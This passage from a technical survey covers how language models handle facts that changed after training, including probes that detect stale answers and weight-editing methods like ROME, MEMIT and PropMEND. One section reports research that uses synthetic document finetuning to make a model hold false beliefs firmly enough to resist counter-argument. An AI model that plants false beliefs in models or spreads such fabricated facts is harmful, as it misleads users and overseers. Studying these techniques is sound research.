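Methods based on confidence or correctness had average AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.56 on the same task. One measure was entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Another was semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers vary. If a model answers "Tuchel" every time, semantic entropy is low, which is taken as a sign that the answer is reliable.

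These low scores say less about the methods than they seem to, because the models got most of the unchanged facts wrong too. Suppose a detector identified wrong answers perfectly and the model was wrong about every drifted fact. The detector would rank a drifted query above an unchanged one only if the model had answered the unchanged one correctly, and would otherwise score them equally. Its AUROC for drift would be

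0.5 + *c*/2,

where *c* is the share of unchanged facts answered correctly. Over all query years, *c* was roughly 8% to 24%, so even this perfect detector of errors would score only about 0.54 to 0.62.

The entropy of individual answers is better evidence that a model can be confident in an outdated answer. Flagging answers above the 80th percentile of entropy missed 55% of stale recalls, and 31% of them had lower entropy than the median correct answer.

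Elbadry and colleagues also compared the direction of the drift probe with those of probes for correctness and uncertainty. All 12 cosines were at most 0.09 in absolute value, where 0 means perpendicular, but unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway. The correctness and uncertainty probes were also nearly perpendicular to each other, even though their scores clearly correlated (−0.13 to −0.40). Emneby and colleagues showed with birth years that a probe's direction depends heavily on how researchers fit it. When Elbadry and colleagues instead computed directions as the difference between two groups' average vectors, the cosine between drift and uncertainty was as high as 0.60.

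A removal test gives firmer evidence that the vectors contain information about drift that the correctness and uncertainty directions don't supply. When those directions were deleted from the vectors and a new drift probe was trained, its AUROC changed by at most 0.002. Deleting ten directions for either property changed it by at most 0.006.

### How a probe can detect a change the model never read about

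Llama-2's training text ended before Josh Shapiro became governor of Pennsylvania, but it could have included the facts that Tom Wolf took office in January 2015 and that the state limits governors to two consecutive four-year terms. Those facts imply that Wolf would be out of office by 2024, whoever replaced him. The probe may be detecting a forecast of this kind.

Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, had already built a forecasting system from text alone. In its full form, their rule lowers confidence in an answer when

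start date + expected duration < date of the question.

In practice they left out the start date and compared the expected duration with the time since training. Their best models predicted the duration of 65% of the changeable facts to within three years. Using these predictions cut the gap between a question-answering system's confidence and its accuracy by half or slightly more, without any information about which facts had changed.

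Elbadry and colleagues tested part of the forecasting explanation with a volatility baseline, which uses none of the model's internals:

*s* = 1 − exp[−ρ(*t* − τ)].

ρ is the number of holder changes per year before the cutoff τ, and *t* is the year in the question. If a club changed coach five times in ten years, ρ is 0.5 and the score two years after the cutoff is 0.63. For a company that changed owner once in 20 years, it is 0.10.

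For the 92% of queries about facts that had changed at least once before the cutoff, the baseline's AUROC was 0.709 and the probe's was 0.905. For the other 8%, the baseline can do no better than chance, while the probe's AUROC was 0.777. So the probe uses information beyond how often a post's holder has changed.

The extra information could still be about the last known holder's tenure. The baseline assumes a constant rate of change, so it gives the same score to a club whose coach arrived last week and one whose coach has stayed for nine years. It also ignores term limits and announced departures. A fairer baseline would include the last holder's start date and the usual length of a term.

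The rise in the probe's scores near the cutoff is consistent with a forecast. Elbadry and colleagues averaged the scores by the year in which the recorded holder changed. The averages were negative for changes long before the cutoff and rose for changes near or after it. Little training text covers a change in the last few months before the cutoff, so the model may still link the post with the previous holder, who by then seems overdue to leave. The slope alone can't prove that the scores reflect a forecast, because averaging over facts that the model stopped learning about at different times would also turn a sharp jump into a gradual rise.

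Another experiment asked two models with different training cutoffs the same questions about facts that changed between those dates. The model with the earlier cutoff received the higher drift score in 97.5% to 99.8% of cases. This rules out a signal that depends only on the question, such as how changeable the fact generally is. The score could still reflect a forecast that the fact will change, since the later model may have stored the new holder of a position, who had just started and wasn't due to leave.

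Those percentages may also be inflated. Each model had its own probe, so a general difference between the two probes' scores could produce the same ordering. Facts that hadn't changed between the cutoffs would be a useful control. One comparison used 985 queries, far more than a fifth of the data, so it probably included facts from the probes' training sets.

The probe also worked on relations it was not trained on. Elbadry and colleagues extended the dataset to 18 relations, trained on 17 and tested on the remaining one, which gave a mean AUROC of 0.821. When they trained on the original four and tested on the other 14, it was 0.785. A general pattern, such as a holder who has served a long time and a question about a much later year, would transfer across relations in this way.

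A forecast would also need stored dates. The AUROC was 0.945 for the quarter of facts whose holders appeared most often near dates or words like "former" in Dolma, a public training corpus. It was 0.782 for the quarter whose holders appeared near them least often. Dolma is only a stand-in for the models' own training text, which isn't public.

Together, these results are most likely explained by a forecast that depends on both the history of the post and the last holder's tenure. Researchers could test this more sharply by comparing two coaches with similar records and tenures, one of whom died or lost his job unexpectedly just after the cutoff. A forecast should give the two clubs similar scores.

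There is no evidence that the models use the probe's direction when they answer. Elbadry and colleagues intervened on the vectors, but along a different direction, the average difference between stale recalls and correct answers about heads of government. Removing it changed none of Llama-2's answers and fewer than 10% of those from three other models. Adding it lowered the outdated holder's logit by 1.7 to 6.5 in all five models tested and raised the current holder's by 0.03 to 4.0, even though the current holder took over after the cutoff. Adding the direction therefore seems to move probability between names the model associates with the post, whether or not the model has stored who took over.

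### Choosing which answers to check

A forecast can still be useful for deciding which answers to look up. Elbadry and colleagues simulated a system that could check 20% of its answers against Wikidata.

| How the system chose answers to check | Stale facts found |
|---|---|
| At random | 20% |
| Semantic entropy | 24% |
| Probe for correctness | 29% |
| Entropy of the first token | 45% |
| Volatility baseline | 49% |
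| Drift probe | 63% |

The volatility baseline did well for a method that needs only a list of past holders and their dates. It also works with models whose internals are inaccessible. The drift probe's advantage over entropy nearly disappeared for facts with no recorded change before the cutoff. Among those facts, the probe found 48% of the stale ones and entropy found 44%.

The simulation gave every checked query the right answer, so it measures only how well each method chooses which queries to check. The paper also reports overall accuracy, but those figures imply that about 65% of the answers were right before any checking, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's own counts of correct answers. The share of stale facts found is therefore the more reliable result.

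### Why a detector for stored conflicts did much worse

*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* describes a linear probe for a different problem, in which a model has stored the newer holder but prefers the older one. The probe's AUROC was 0.47 to 0.66 on subjects left out of training. An earlier version, which allowed the same subject in both the training and test sets, scored 0.60 to 0.69.

| | Drift probe | Conflict detector |
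|---|---|---|
| Positive case | the holder changed after the cutoff | the old name leads without a date and the new name leads with one |
| Negative case | no change since the cutoff | any other recorded succession |
| Date in the question | yes | no |
| Source of the vector | first token of the answer | last token of the question |
| AUROC | 0.80–0.93 | 0.47–0.66 |

For a model whose training text runs to the end of 2023, the identity of Harlow Mills's chief executive hasn't drifted as long as Cole keeps the job. The drift probe should give a low score, but the model may still answer "Ruiz", an error that even a perfect drift detector would miss.

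Knowing whether a fact can change can't help the conflict detector much, because every record in its dataset describes a post that really did pass from one person to another. The detector has to predict how a particular model will rank two names whose scores are often close. Only 2% to 7% of the test records were conflicts, and the training sets had just 123 to 399 examples of them.

The detector's false alarms suggest it learned which kinds of post tend to have conflicts. With Mistral, it wrongly flagged 29% of heads of state and 26% of chief executives without a conflict, compared with 6% to 13% for the three more common relations. Across the four models, it caught only 3% to 23% of conflicts at the main threshold.

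Developers may be able to reduce these conflicts without detecting them, by adding the date to every question about a current holder. Putting a date before the question reverses most of the conflicts, and it left the model's preference unchanged for 93% to 98% of the control facts. Adding the date wouldn't help with drifted facts, because the model has no newer name to recover.

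## Whether editing one fact updates the facts that depend on it

Retraining a model to add a change it never stored is expensive, so researchers have developed knowledge editing, which changes a fact that a model gives, usually by a small, targeted change to its weights. Getting a model to name a new prime minister this way is fairly easy. But the model should then also change its answer to who the prime minister's spouse is. Such further changes are called the edit's ripple effect, and most editing methods produce few of them.

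### How an edit to the weights works

Stronger methods have replaced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), but many of them build on it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact. They added noise to the subject of prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which made the right answer less likely, and then restored the model's internal vectors one at a time. Restoring a middle-layer vector at the subject's last token recovered much of the right answer's probability, mainly through the MLPs there. In Geva and colleagues' later account of factual recall, MLPs also add information at that token.

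An MLP contains two weight matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear step, turns a token's vector into another vector called a key, *k*. The second, *W*, turns the key into a value, *Wk*, which the layer adds to the residual stream. ROME treats *W* as a memory that returns a value for each key, and it computes two vectors for each edit:

- The key *k*\* stands for the subject. ROME puts about 50 short random texts before the subject's name and averages the keys at the name's last token.
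- The value *v*\* stands for the new answer. ROME searches for an MLP output at that token that makes the model give the new answer without much changing how it continues "[subject] is a".

It then replaces *W* with

*Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*).

*C* is *KK*ᵀ, where the columns of *K* are keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, and ᵀ turns columns into rows. Λ is a column and (*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ is a row, so their product is a matrix of rank one. Of all the matrices that turn *k*\* into exactly *v*\*, the edited matrix changes the values of the sampled keys least, as measured by squared error.

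Multiplying *Ŵ* by any other key *k* shows how far the edit reaches:

*Ŵk* = *Wk* + *f*(*k*)(*v*\* − *Wk*\*), where *f*(*k*) = (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*) / (*k*\*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*\*).

For the edited subject, *f* is 1 and the whole change applies. A key with *f* = 0.1 gets a tenth of it. The formula has no term for the new fact's logical consequences. The edit can affect another question only if that question produces a key that overlaps with *k*\*, or if later layers happen to use the changed value.

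ROME works very well on the edited fact itself. Meng and colleagues tested it on GPT-J with 2,000 invented facts. The new answer became more probable than the old one for 99.9% of them, and for 99.1% of reworded prompts. The old answer should have remained more probable for similar subjects, and it was in 78.9% of cases, compared with 83.0% before the edit. But the edits work in only one direction. Editing the model's answers about the Space Needle does not change its answer about Seattle's iconic landmark, which needs a separate edit.

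### A new prime minister

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses the change of British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak as an example, omitting Liz Truss, who served for seven weeks between them. To make this edit, ROME would take the key at "Kingdom" in "United Kingdom" and find a value that makes "Rishi Sunak" follow "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is". The edit should also change several other answers but leave many as they were.

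| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Who is married to the British prime minister? | Carrie Johnson | Akshata Murty |
| In which city was the prime minister born? | New York | Southampton |
| Is Rishi Sunak the prime minister? | no | yes |
| Is Boris Johnson the prime minister? | yes | no |
| Which party does the prime minister belong to? | Conservative | Conservative |
| Who is married to Boris Johnson? | Carrie Johnson | Carrie Johnson |
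| What is the capital of the United Kingdom? | London | London |

The prime minister's party depends on who holds the office, but replacing Johnson with Sunak leaves it the same because both are Conservatives. A question about the party therefore can't show whether the edit has changed the facts that depend on it. Questions that name Sunak or Johnson reverse the edited fact by starting from the person instead of the country, so a ROME edit to "United Kingdom" probably wouldn't change the answers. The model should still name Johnson as prime minister in 2020, but the two standard tests of ripple effects don't include questions about past dates.

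### Six kinds of test question

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces one of those tests, RippleEdits, which is built from Wikidata. The paper illustrates the test's six criteria with an invented edit that gives the musician Prince a brother called Nicholas Carminowe.

| Criterion | What should hold after the edit |
|---|---|
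| Logical generalization | Carminowe's sibling is Prince |
| Compositionality I | the professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson, the same man, also has Carminowe as a sibling |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is still the same woman |

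RippleEdits has 4,000 edits, with an average of 19 to 27 test questions per edit, depending on the subset. Half of the edits are real facts that volunteers added or modified in Wikidata in the 250 days after July 2022. The other half are false, with 1,000 about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 about popular ones. A real edit does not necessarily reflect a recent change in the world, because volunteers can add a fact to Wikidata long after it became true.

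Cohen and colleagues compared ROME with MEMIT and MEND. MEMIT extends ROME to edit many facts across several layers. MEND trains a second network to convert the gradient for a new fact (the direction in which ordinary training would move the weights) into a more local edit. The table gives accuracy on GPT-2 XL, averaged over the three subsets.

| | Logical generalization | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
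|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 26.5% | 37.9% | 37.7% | 37.6% |
| MEMIT | 29.0% | 35.3% | 39.1% | 39.1% |
| MEND | 39.1% | 17.0% | 13.6% | 34.4% |

Averaged over all six criteria, the methods scored between 38% and 66%, depending on the model and subset. These averages make the methods look better than they are, partly because they include subject aliasing, where scores were never below about 87% but the edit only has to hold when the subject is called by another name. The scores also leave out failed edits and questions whose supporting facts the model didn't know beforehand, so each method is scored on a different set of questions. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that this filtering left anywhere from 18 to 99 of 100 edits, and warns against comparing the resulting scores directly.

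When models edited with ROME failed a test question, they usually didn't return to their original answer. In a sample of failures from three models, 20% to 27% of replies gave that answer. The rest were other wrong answers, unrelated text or something like "unknown". So an edit can stop a model from giving an outdated answer to a related question without making it give the new one. For example, a model edited to name Sunak as prime minister might stop naming Carrie Johnson as the prime minister's wife but never name Akshata Murty.

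### Putting the new fact in the prompt

Cohen and colleagues also tried starting the prompt with "Imagine that" followed by the new fact, without changing the weights. Averaged over the subsets, this beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights, and by 29 points on the 7-billion-weight LLaMA. With GPT-3, it scored 82.8% on the recent real facts and 77.7% on the invented facts about popular subjects.

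Performance was much worse on logical generalization, where GPT-3 scored only 33.3% on the recent facts. GPT-3 declined to answer about half of a sample of these questions, perhaps partly because the prompt told it to imagine something.

The advantage also depends on the model. *RippleCOT* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that on RippleEdits, the "Imagine that" prompt scored 82.0% to ROME's 68.7% with Vicuna-7B, but 26.1% to ROME's 48.4% with GPT-J, an older model not trained to follow instructions.

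*On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) avoids the problem of unequal question sets by using the same subjects for every method and checking that each edit had been applied. On Qwen2.5-7B, retrieving the new fact and adding it to the prompt scored 43.8%, so it still failed more than half of the questions. ROME scored 14.5%, and AlphaEdit, a newer relative of ROME that confines its changes to directions that don't affect a set of stored keys, scored 16.8%.

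### Questions that chain several facts

The question "Who is married to the British prime minister?" depends on two facts, one linking the country to Sunak and one linking Sunak to Murty. MQuAKE consists of such questions, each depending on a chain of two to four facts. One part of it uses invented changes, such as making the engineer James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E* and moving the University of Glasgow's headquarters to Beijing. The other part, MQuAKE-T, has 1,868 questions based on real differences between the April 2021 and April 2023 versions of Wikidata. Zhong and colleagues found that most of those differences were only changes in how Wikidata classifies things, so they selected by hand six relations in which a difference usually meant that a new person had taken office.

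They kept only chains in which GPT-J could recall every unedited fact. They gave the model credit for a question if it answered any one of three wordings correctly, which is generous.

On the real changes, a GPT-J model edited with ROME named the new office holder every time and recalled all the individual facts in the chain in 97.7% of cases, but it answered 0.3% of the chained questions correctly. Before the edit, it answered 34.3% of them correctly for the old office holder.

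Having the model write out the intermediate steps helped. The first five rows of the table are Zhong and colleagues' results for GPT-J. The model wrote out the steps in all of these except MeLLo, which splits the question into parts. The last two rows are Zhao and colleagues' results for the same model.

| Chained questions answered correctly | Real changes | Invented changes |
|---|---|---|
| No edit, marked against the old answers | 46.8% | 39.5% |
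| ROME | 11.3% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 4.8% | 11.8% |
| MEND | 38.2% | 11.7% |
| MeLLo | 85.9% | 38.9% |
| "Imagine that" and the new fact | 71.8% | 67.2% |
| RippleCoT | 83.2% | 81.7% |

MeLLo keeps the edits in a list outside the model. The model splits a question into parts and answers the first from its stored knowledge. A search program then finds the most similar edit in the list, and the model corrects its answer if the edit conflicts with it. RippleCoT puts the new fact in the prompt and adds five worked examples, each containing a new fact, a question, the reasoning and the answer.

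Methods that supply the new fact as text therefore keep their advantage on real changes, but it is less clear which of them is best. Zhao and colleagues list MeLLo at 46.8% on the real changes, well behind RippleCoT, but Zhong and colleagues reported 85.9% for MeLLo with one edit at a time, which would put it slightly ahead. RippleCoT's worked examples also come from MQuAKE, so they show the model exactly the type of question it will be tested on.

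The two columns differ in more than whether the changes really happened. Each question about a real change involves one edit and usually two facts, while a question about an invented change can involve four edits and four facts. Zhong and colleagues suspect that MEND does well on real changes because it is particularly effective for a few relations, such as head of state.

Applying many edits at once is harder. When Zhong and colleagues applied the edits for all 1,868 real questions together, accuracy on the chained questions was 0% with MEMIT, 4.6% with MEND, and, with MeLLo, 30.7% using GPT-J and 85.5% using GPT-3.5. MeLLo has trouble finding the right edit in a long list, but much less so with GPT-3.5.

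### Why edits fail to spread

One possible reason, suggested by ROME's formula, is that "British prime minister" produces a different key from "United Kingdom", so the edit may hardly apply to it. Even if the model retrieves Sunak internally, his name is not in the prompt, so the early MLPs that normally add facts about a named person have no token for him to process. If the model first writes "The prime minister is Rishi Sunak", his name is in the text and the model can recall facts about him in the usual way. That would explain why writing out the steps raised ROME's score from 0.3% to 11.3%, although Zhong and colleagues did not trace what happened inside the model.

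Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for a more general predictor and proposed GradSim:

GradSim(*x*, *y*) = cos(∇*P*(*aₓ* | *qₓ*), ∇*P*(*a*ᵧ | *q*ᵧ)).

Here *qₓ* and *aₓ* are a question and answer about the fact to be edited, and *q*ᵧ and *a*ᵧ are a question and answer about a related fact. The gradient ∇*P* gives how much a small increase in each weight would raise the answer's probability. GradSim is 1 if the two gradients point in the same direction.

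Suppose an edit moves the weights a small step of size η along the first gradient, *gₓ*. The probability of the related answer then changes by approximately

η · |*gₓ*| · |*g*ᵧ| · GradSim(*x*, *y*).

If GradSim is near zero, the edit barely changes the related answer, even when the two facts are closely connected logically. Real edits are larger than the formula assumes and don't follow the gradient exactly, so the formula only gives a reason to expect a correlation between GradSim and how much the related answer changes.

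Qin and colleagues tested GradSim on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2-7B, using ROME and MEMIT to make the edits. They mostly used RippleEdits' invented facts about popular subjects, but also its recent real facts. GradSim's correlation with success on the related questions was as high as 0.85. The data points form two clusters, which they attribute to edits that worked and edits that didn't, so part of the correlation may come from the gap between the clusters. They found no significant correlation for facts that should stay the same.

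They also examined three kinds of failure, using an invented edit that makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria:

- After the edit, models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the statement and its negation are very similar, so both became more likely together.
- Asked which language DiCaprio speaks, models often answered "Syria" instead of "Arabic". For that question, "Syria" had a much higher GradSim with the edit than "Arabic" did.
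- An edit made in one language often had no effect in the other in Baichuan, a Chinese–English model. GradSim between the two languages was close to zero.

Qin and colleagues' abstract attributes all three failures to low GradSim, but the negation failure occurs when GradSim is high. The measure seems to predict whether a change will carry over to another question, regardless of whether it should. An edited model could also complete "The prime minister is not" with "Rishi Sunak".

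### Edits that reach unrelated facts

The same process can damage facts with no logical connection to the edit. Baser, Yildiz and colleagues open *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) with an edit to a political fact that changes the model's answer about music. They predict such side effects using the cosine between the two facts' internal vectors, a simpler measure than GradSim. Each vector is taken before any edit, from a single middle layer at the last token of the fact's subject. They call facts with similar vectors entangled.

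Baser and colleagues measured how far each of 1,000 edits shifted the model's output for another fact, using five editing methods on GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. The rank correlation between the shift and their measure, CLaRE, was 0.70 to 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim. A result like this is expected from ROME's formula, which gives another subject a share of the change that depends on how similar the two subjects' keys are. But they chose the 1,000 pairs to cover a wide range of shifts, which tends to raise a correlation. They also measured only the size of each shift, so a developer can use a high CLaRE score to find answers that may change, but not to tell whether a change is a useful update or damage.

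Wang, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing*, use "ripple effect" only for the damage an edit does to other facts. They found that even the best method they tested seriously affected about 16.5% of unrelated facts. Retraining the model on the worst-affected facts after an edit cut the damage by about 55%. A single ROME edit barely changed how well the model predicted other facts, but after 50 edits within one part of a knowledge graph, the model's perplexity on those facts had risen by 65 to 99. After 50 MEMIT edits, it had changed by less than 3.

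### Training an editor to spread the change

MEND trains an editing network to make edits that still work when someone rewords the question. In *PropMEND*, Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) kept this design but trained the network to make edits that also update the answers to questions that depend on the edited fact. For each training example, the network takes the gradient for a sentence such as "Keir Starmer was elected prime minister of the UK", modifies it and applies it to the model. The training penalty is the edited model's average −log *p* over the right answers to questions whose answers depend on that fact, such as what year the prime minister was born.

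Liu and colleagues also noticed that in nearly half of the RippleEdits questions whose answers should reflect the edit, the right answer appears word for word in the edited sentence. A model can answer those questions by repeating what it was just trained on. Using a Llama model with 1 billion weights, they scored those questions separately from the rest of the questions whose answers should reflect the edit.

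| | Answer in the edited sentence | Answer not in it |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 11.6% | 9.2% |
| Ordinary training on the sentence | 76.0% | 7.8% |
| MEMIT | 22.5% | 12.7% |
| MEND | 64.5% | 8.2% |
| PropMEND | 75.7% | 22.4% |
| New fact placed in the prompt | 36.7% | 22.4% |

Only the last column tests whether the edit updates dependent facts, and on that test the older methods barely improve on the unedited model. PropMEND more than doubles the unedited score and matches the score from putting the new fact in the prompt. It also does slightly better than the unedited model on facts that should stay the same. The absolute score is low partly because a model this small hasn't stored many of the supporting facts. If it has never stored the names of Starmer's siblings, editing who is prime minister won't enable it to name them.

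These results mix real and invented edits, so they don't show whether the gain holds for real changes. The editing network had also trained on other RippleEdits questions, which follow the same templates. To test it on less familiar questions, Liu and colleagues invented people such as Adam Jacobson, who was born in the US, lived in South Korea and died in China, and asked about the currency of the country where he was born. PropMEND answered 64.0% of these questions correctly when it had trained on the same relations and countries, but only 17.7% when both were new. It seems to have learned mainly how particular kinds of fact depend on each other.

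### Editing neighbouring facts together

Another approach is to work out the dependent facts first and edit them along with the main one. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, do this with a method called JNO. For each edit, logical rules and a language model produce a list of facts that should change and a list of facts that should stay. JNO then chooses a value *v* for each fact on the first list by minimising

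Σ −log *P*(*oᵢ*\* | *vᵢ*) + α Σ (1 + *dᵢ*)‖*vᵢ* − *Wkᵢ*‖² + β Σ *sᵢⱼ*‖*vᵢ* − *vⱼ*‖².

The first sum is small when each value produces its new answer, *oᵢ*\*. The second penalises large changes, especially for a fact whose key is similar to the key of a fact that should stay the same (a high *dᵢ*). The third keeps the values of two facts close together when their keys are close (a high *sᵢⱼ*), because one matrix can't easily give very different values to nearly identical keys. The constants α and β set the balance between the three sums. JNO skips the edit if some of the chosen values still wouldn't produce the right answers, which happened for about 4% of requests with Llama 3 8B.

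| Llama 3 8B | ROME | AlphaEdit | JNO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edit itself | 96.3% | 99.2% | 96.2% |
| Logical generalization | 53.8% | 60.5% | 72.1% |
| Reasoning from the new fact | 37.3% | 43.2% | 58.2% |
| Relation specificity | 36.1% | 55.7% | 72.4% |

JNO is slightly less reliable on the edited fact but does better on related questions. It can refuse difficult edits, but it still beat AlphaEdit on all the related questions when it had to make every edit, so refusals are not the main reason for its lead.

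Huang and colleagues gave every method the same lists, so the baselines in this table also edited the dependent facts directly. The scores measure how well a method can write a group of related facts into the weights without damaging others, not whether a model edited to name Sunak would work out anything about his wife. All 839 edits were invented facts about popular subjects, so there is no evidence yet that JNO's gains hold for real changes. Supplying the dependent facts might be practical for an organised reform like Vietnam's, where an official table lists what changed, but for most news, finding those facts is a large part of the work.

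### Training on documents about the new fact

A model normally learns about a change from many different texts, and researchers can imitate this by generating such texts. In *synthetic document finetuning*, a language model produces news articles, textbook passages and other documents written as if the new fact were true, and the target model trains on them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with AlphaEdit and with a persuasive system prompt, using Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, the researchers trained the model on 40,000 generated documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages, because without the web pages it brought up the new fact in unrelated conversations.

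Researchers tested 24 false facts with questions several steps removed from each fact. For example, a model trained on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models that were trained on documents containing the false fact, or given it in a prompt, usually gave answers consistent with it. Editing with AlphaEdit often established only one aspect of the fact.

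In one test, a second model argued for four turns that the new fact was false. Models that had the fact only in the prompt often abandoned it, while those trained on documents about it mostly kept to it, except when the claim was absurd. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a method that combines the two. It trains a model on a few hundred documents for each of many facts, always with the fact stated in the system prompt, so that the model learns to treat whatever the prompt states as true. This worked better than prompting alone, but the model still gave way to repeated objections more than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

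Variety in the training documents appears to matter a great deal. Slocum and colleagues found that diverse documents spread a fact much further than paraphrases of one description, and in Liu and colleagues' experiment, training on a single sentence didn't spread the fact at all. But the diverse documents are based on a detailed description of a world in which the fact is true, including some of its implications. As with JNO, part of the ripple effect may come from consequences that someone has already written out.

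All 24 facts were false, which limits what can be learned from the experiment about real changes. One group concerned events after the model's training cutoff. For example, one false fact was that Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, in January 2025, when it actually joined that month. Slocum and colleagues picked surprising real events and often wrote false versions in which they never happened. The model tended to agree with these versions even before it was trained on them. So the facts that most resemble news mostly tested whether a model could keep treating the world as unchanged. A fairer test would train the model on documents about Indonesia's actual entry and then ask how many members BRICS has.

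## Editing a change as an event that leaves the past true

If a developer uses ROME to make a model answer "Leo XIV" instead of "Francis" when asked who is pope, the edited model should still answer "Francis" when asked who was pope in 2020. The standard tests of ripple effects don't include questions about past dates, so the model could pass them even if the edit had erased the fact that Francis was ever pope.

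### Dated edits and lost predecessors

Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2023) gave the first full statement of this problem in *History Matters*. They point out that editing methods treat updates as corrections. They use the term "temporal knowledge editing" for updating a fact without losing its past. Each edit consists of two dated facts, one for the old holder and one for the new.

Their test, ATOKE, has 8,820 chains of dated facts from YAGO, a knowledge base built mainly from Wikipedia. Each chain starts with the latest holder that GPT-J could recall and ends with an invented future one, so that newer models also have something to learn. After an edit from Obama to Trump, for example, the questions cover who is president now and who was president from 2017 to 2021, from 2009 to 2017, and in the previous term.

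The table gives the percentage of correct answers after one edit. The second figure in each cell is for the same method combined with METO, the remedy Yin and colleagues propose.

| Without → with METO | New holder, dated question | New holder, "current" | Old holder, dated question | Old holder, "previous" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 100 → 100 | 82 → 79 | 2 → 20 | 2 → 16 |
| MEMIT | 100 → 86 | 75 → 74 | 2 → 30 | 1 → 24 |
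| MEND | 80 → 83 | 32 → 25 | 2 → 30 | 1 → 30 |

Yin and colleagues report no scores for the unedited model, so the exact loss is uncertain. It must be large, though, because GPT-J recalled each of the old holders before the edit.

The edits included dates but still affected other years, perhaps because ROME stores its change under a key taken at the subject's last token. In "Who was the President of the United States from 2009 to 2017?", the years come after "States", so the key is the same whatever years follow, and the edit applies in full. Later layers could still use the years, but ROME optimizes the change only to make the model produce the new name. *PRISM Edit* (2026) reports causal tracing that fits this explanation: early MLPs retrieve information about the subject regardless of the date, and later layers adjust it to the date.

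METO first queries the model for its existing answer. It then edits both the old and new holders into the model, each with dates. It also edits the dates themselves, so that "Donald Trump is the President of the United States from" continues with "2017 to 2021". This recovers some of the old answers, but the model still answers at least 70% of the dated questions about the old holder incorrectly. With MEMIT, METO also lowers the score on the new holder by 13 points. After a chain of successive edits, the models gave the right earlier holder in about 0.3% of cases without METO and 16% to 22% with it, excluding a weak fine-tuning method.

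METO also restores only the holder that the model gave as current before the edit. Yin and colleagues assume that the model already represents earlier holders as past, so METO doesn't need to restore them. But if the key is the same for every year, an edit from Obama to Trump could also erase George W. Bush's term. ATOKE can't detect this, because its chains begin with the model's original answer for the current holder, here Obama.

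### Keeping the dates outside the weights

*Multi-hop Question Answering under Temporal Knowledge Editing* (Cheng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents TempLE-MQA, a system that stores dated facts in a graph instead of changing the model's weights. A language model converts each old and new fact into a subject, relation, object, start time and end time. Given a question, the model plans the chain of relations to follow and extracts the period asked about. At each step, a program finds facts about the right subject, discards those with the wrong dates and picks the one whose relation and type of answer best match. If nothing matches well enough, the language model answers from the knowledge in its weights.

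With GPT-J and all the ATOKE edits loaded together, TempLE-MQA correctly answered 98% of the dated questions about new holders and 97% of those about old ones. But the graph contained both the old and new holders, so these scores show that looking up a dated record works, not that the model kept its own memory of the past. On another test, where the graph had no matching facts about the past, TempLE-MQA with GPT-3.5 correctly answered only 33% to 41% of the questions about earlier periods.

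The date filter may also be too strict. As printed in the paper, the rule accepts a fact only if its whole interval lies within the period asked about. This works for "from 2009 to 2017", the style of ATOKE's sample questions, but it would discard Obama's presidency when the question is about 2012. Cheng and colleagues left out questions about the "previous" holder because their system needs explicit dates.

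### What one changed fact leaves open

Even with the right dates, a new holder's name leaves a lot undecided. Leo XIV's election could have followed a death, as it did, or a resignation like Benedict XVI's. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EVEDIT*, introduce two terms for what is missing. The deduction anchor is the set of old beliefs that stay fixed during an edit. The editing boundary is everything that follows from those beliefs together with the new fact:

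boundary = B(anchor ∪ edit),

where B stands for all the logical consequences of a set of statements. The edited model should drop any old belief that the boundary contradicts.

Suppose a model has stored three background beliefs: Francis became pope in 2013, there is only one pope at a time, and a pope leaves office only by dying or resigning. It has also stored that Francis is alive and hasn't resigned. The edit is "Leo XIV is pope".

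| Old beliefs that stay fixed | What follows about Francis |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing, not even that he has left office |
| The background beliefs and "he hasn't resigned" | He is dead |
| The background beliefs and "he is alive" | He has resigned |
| All five | A contradiction |

Each of the five beliefs, on its own, is compatible with the edit, so an editor that removed only beliefs directly in conflict with the edit would keep all five. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Liu and colleagues expect a language model to become less certain instead. They tested this by adding invented statements to the prompt, which placed a city near another city in a different country. The models then assigned a lower probability to their top answer for the city's country.

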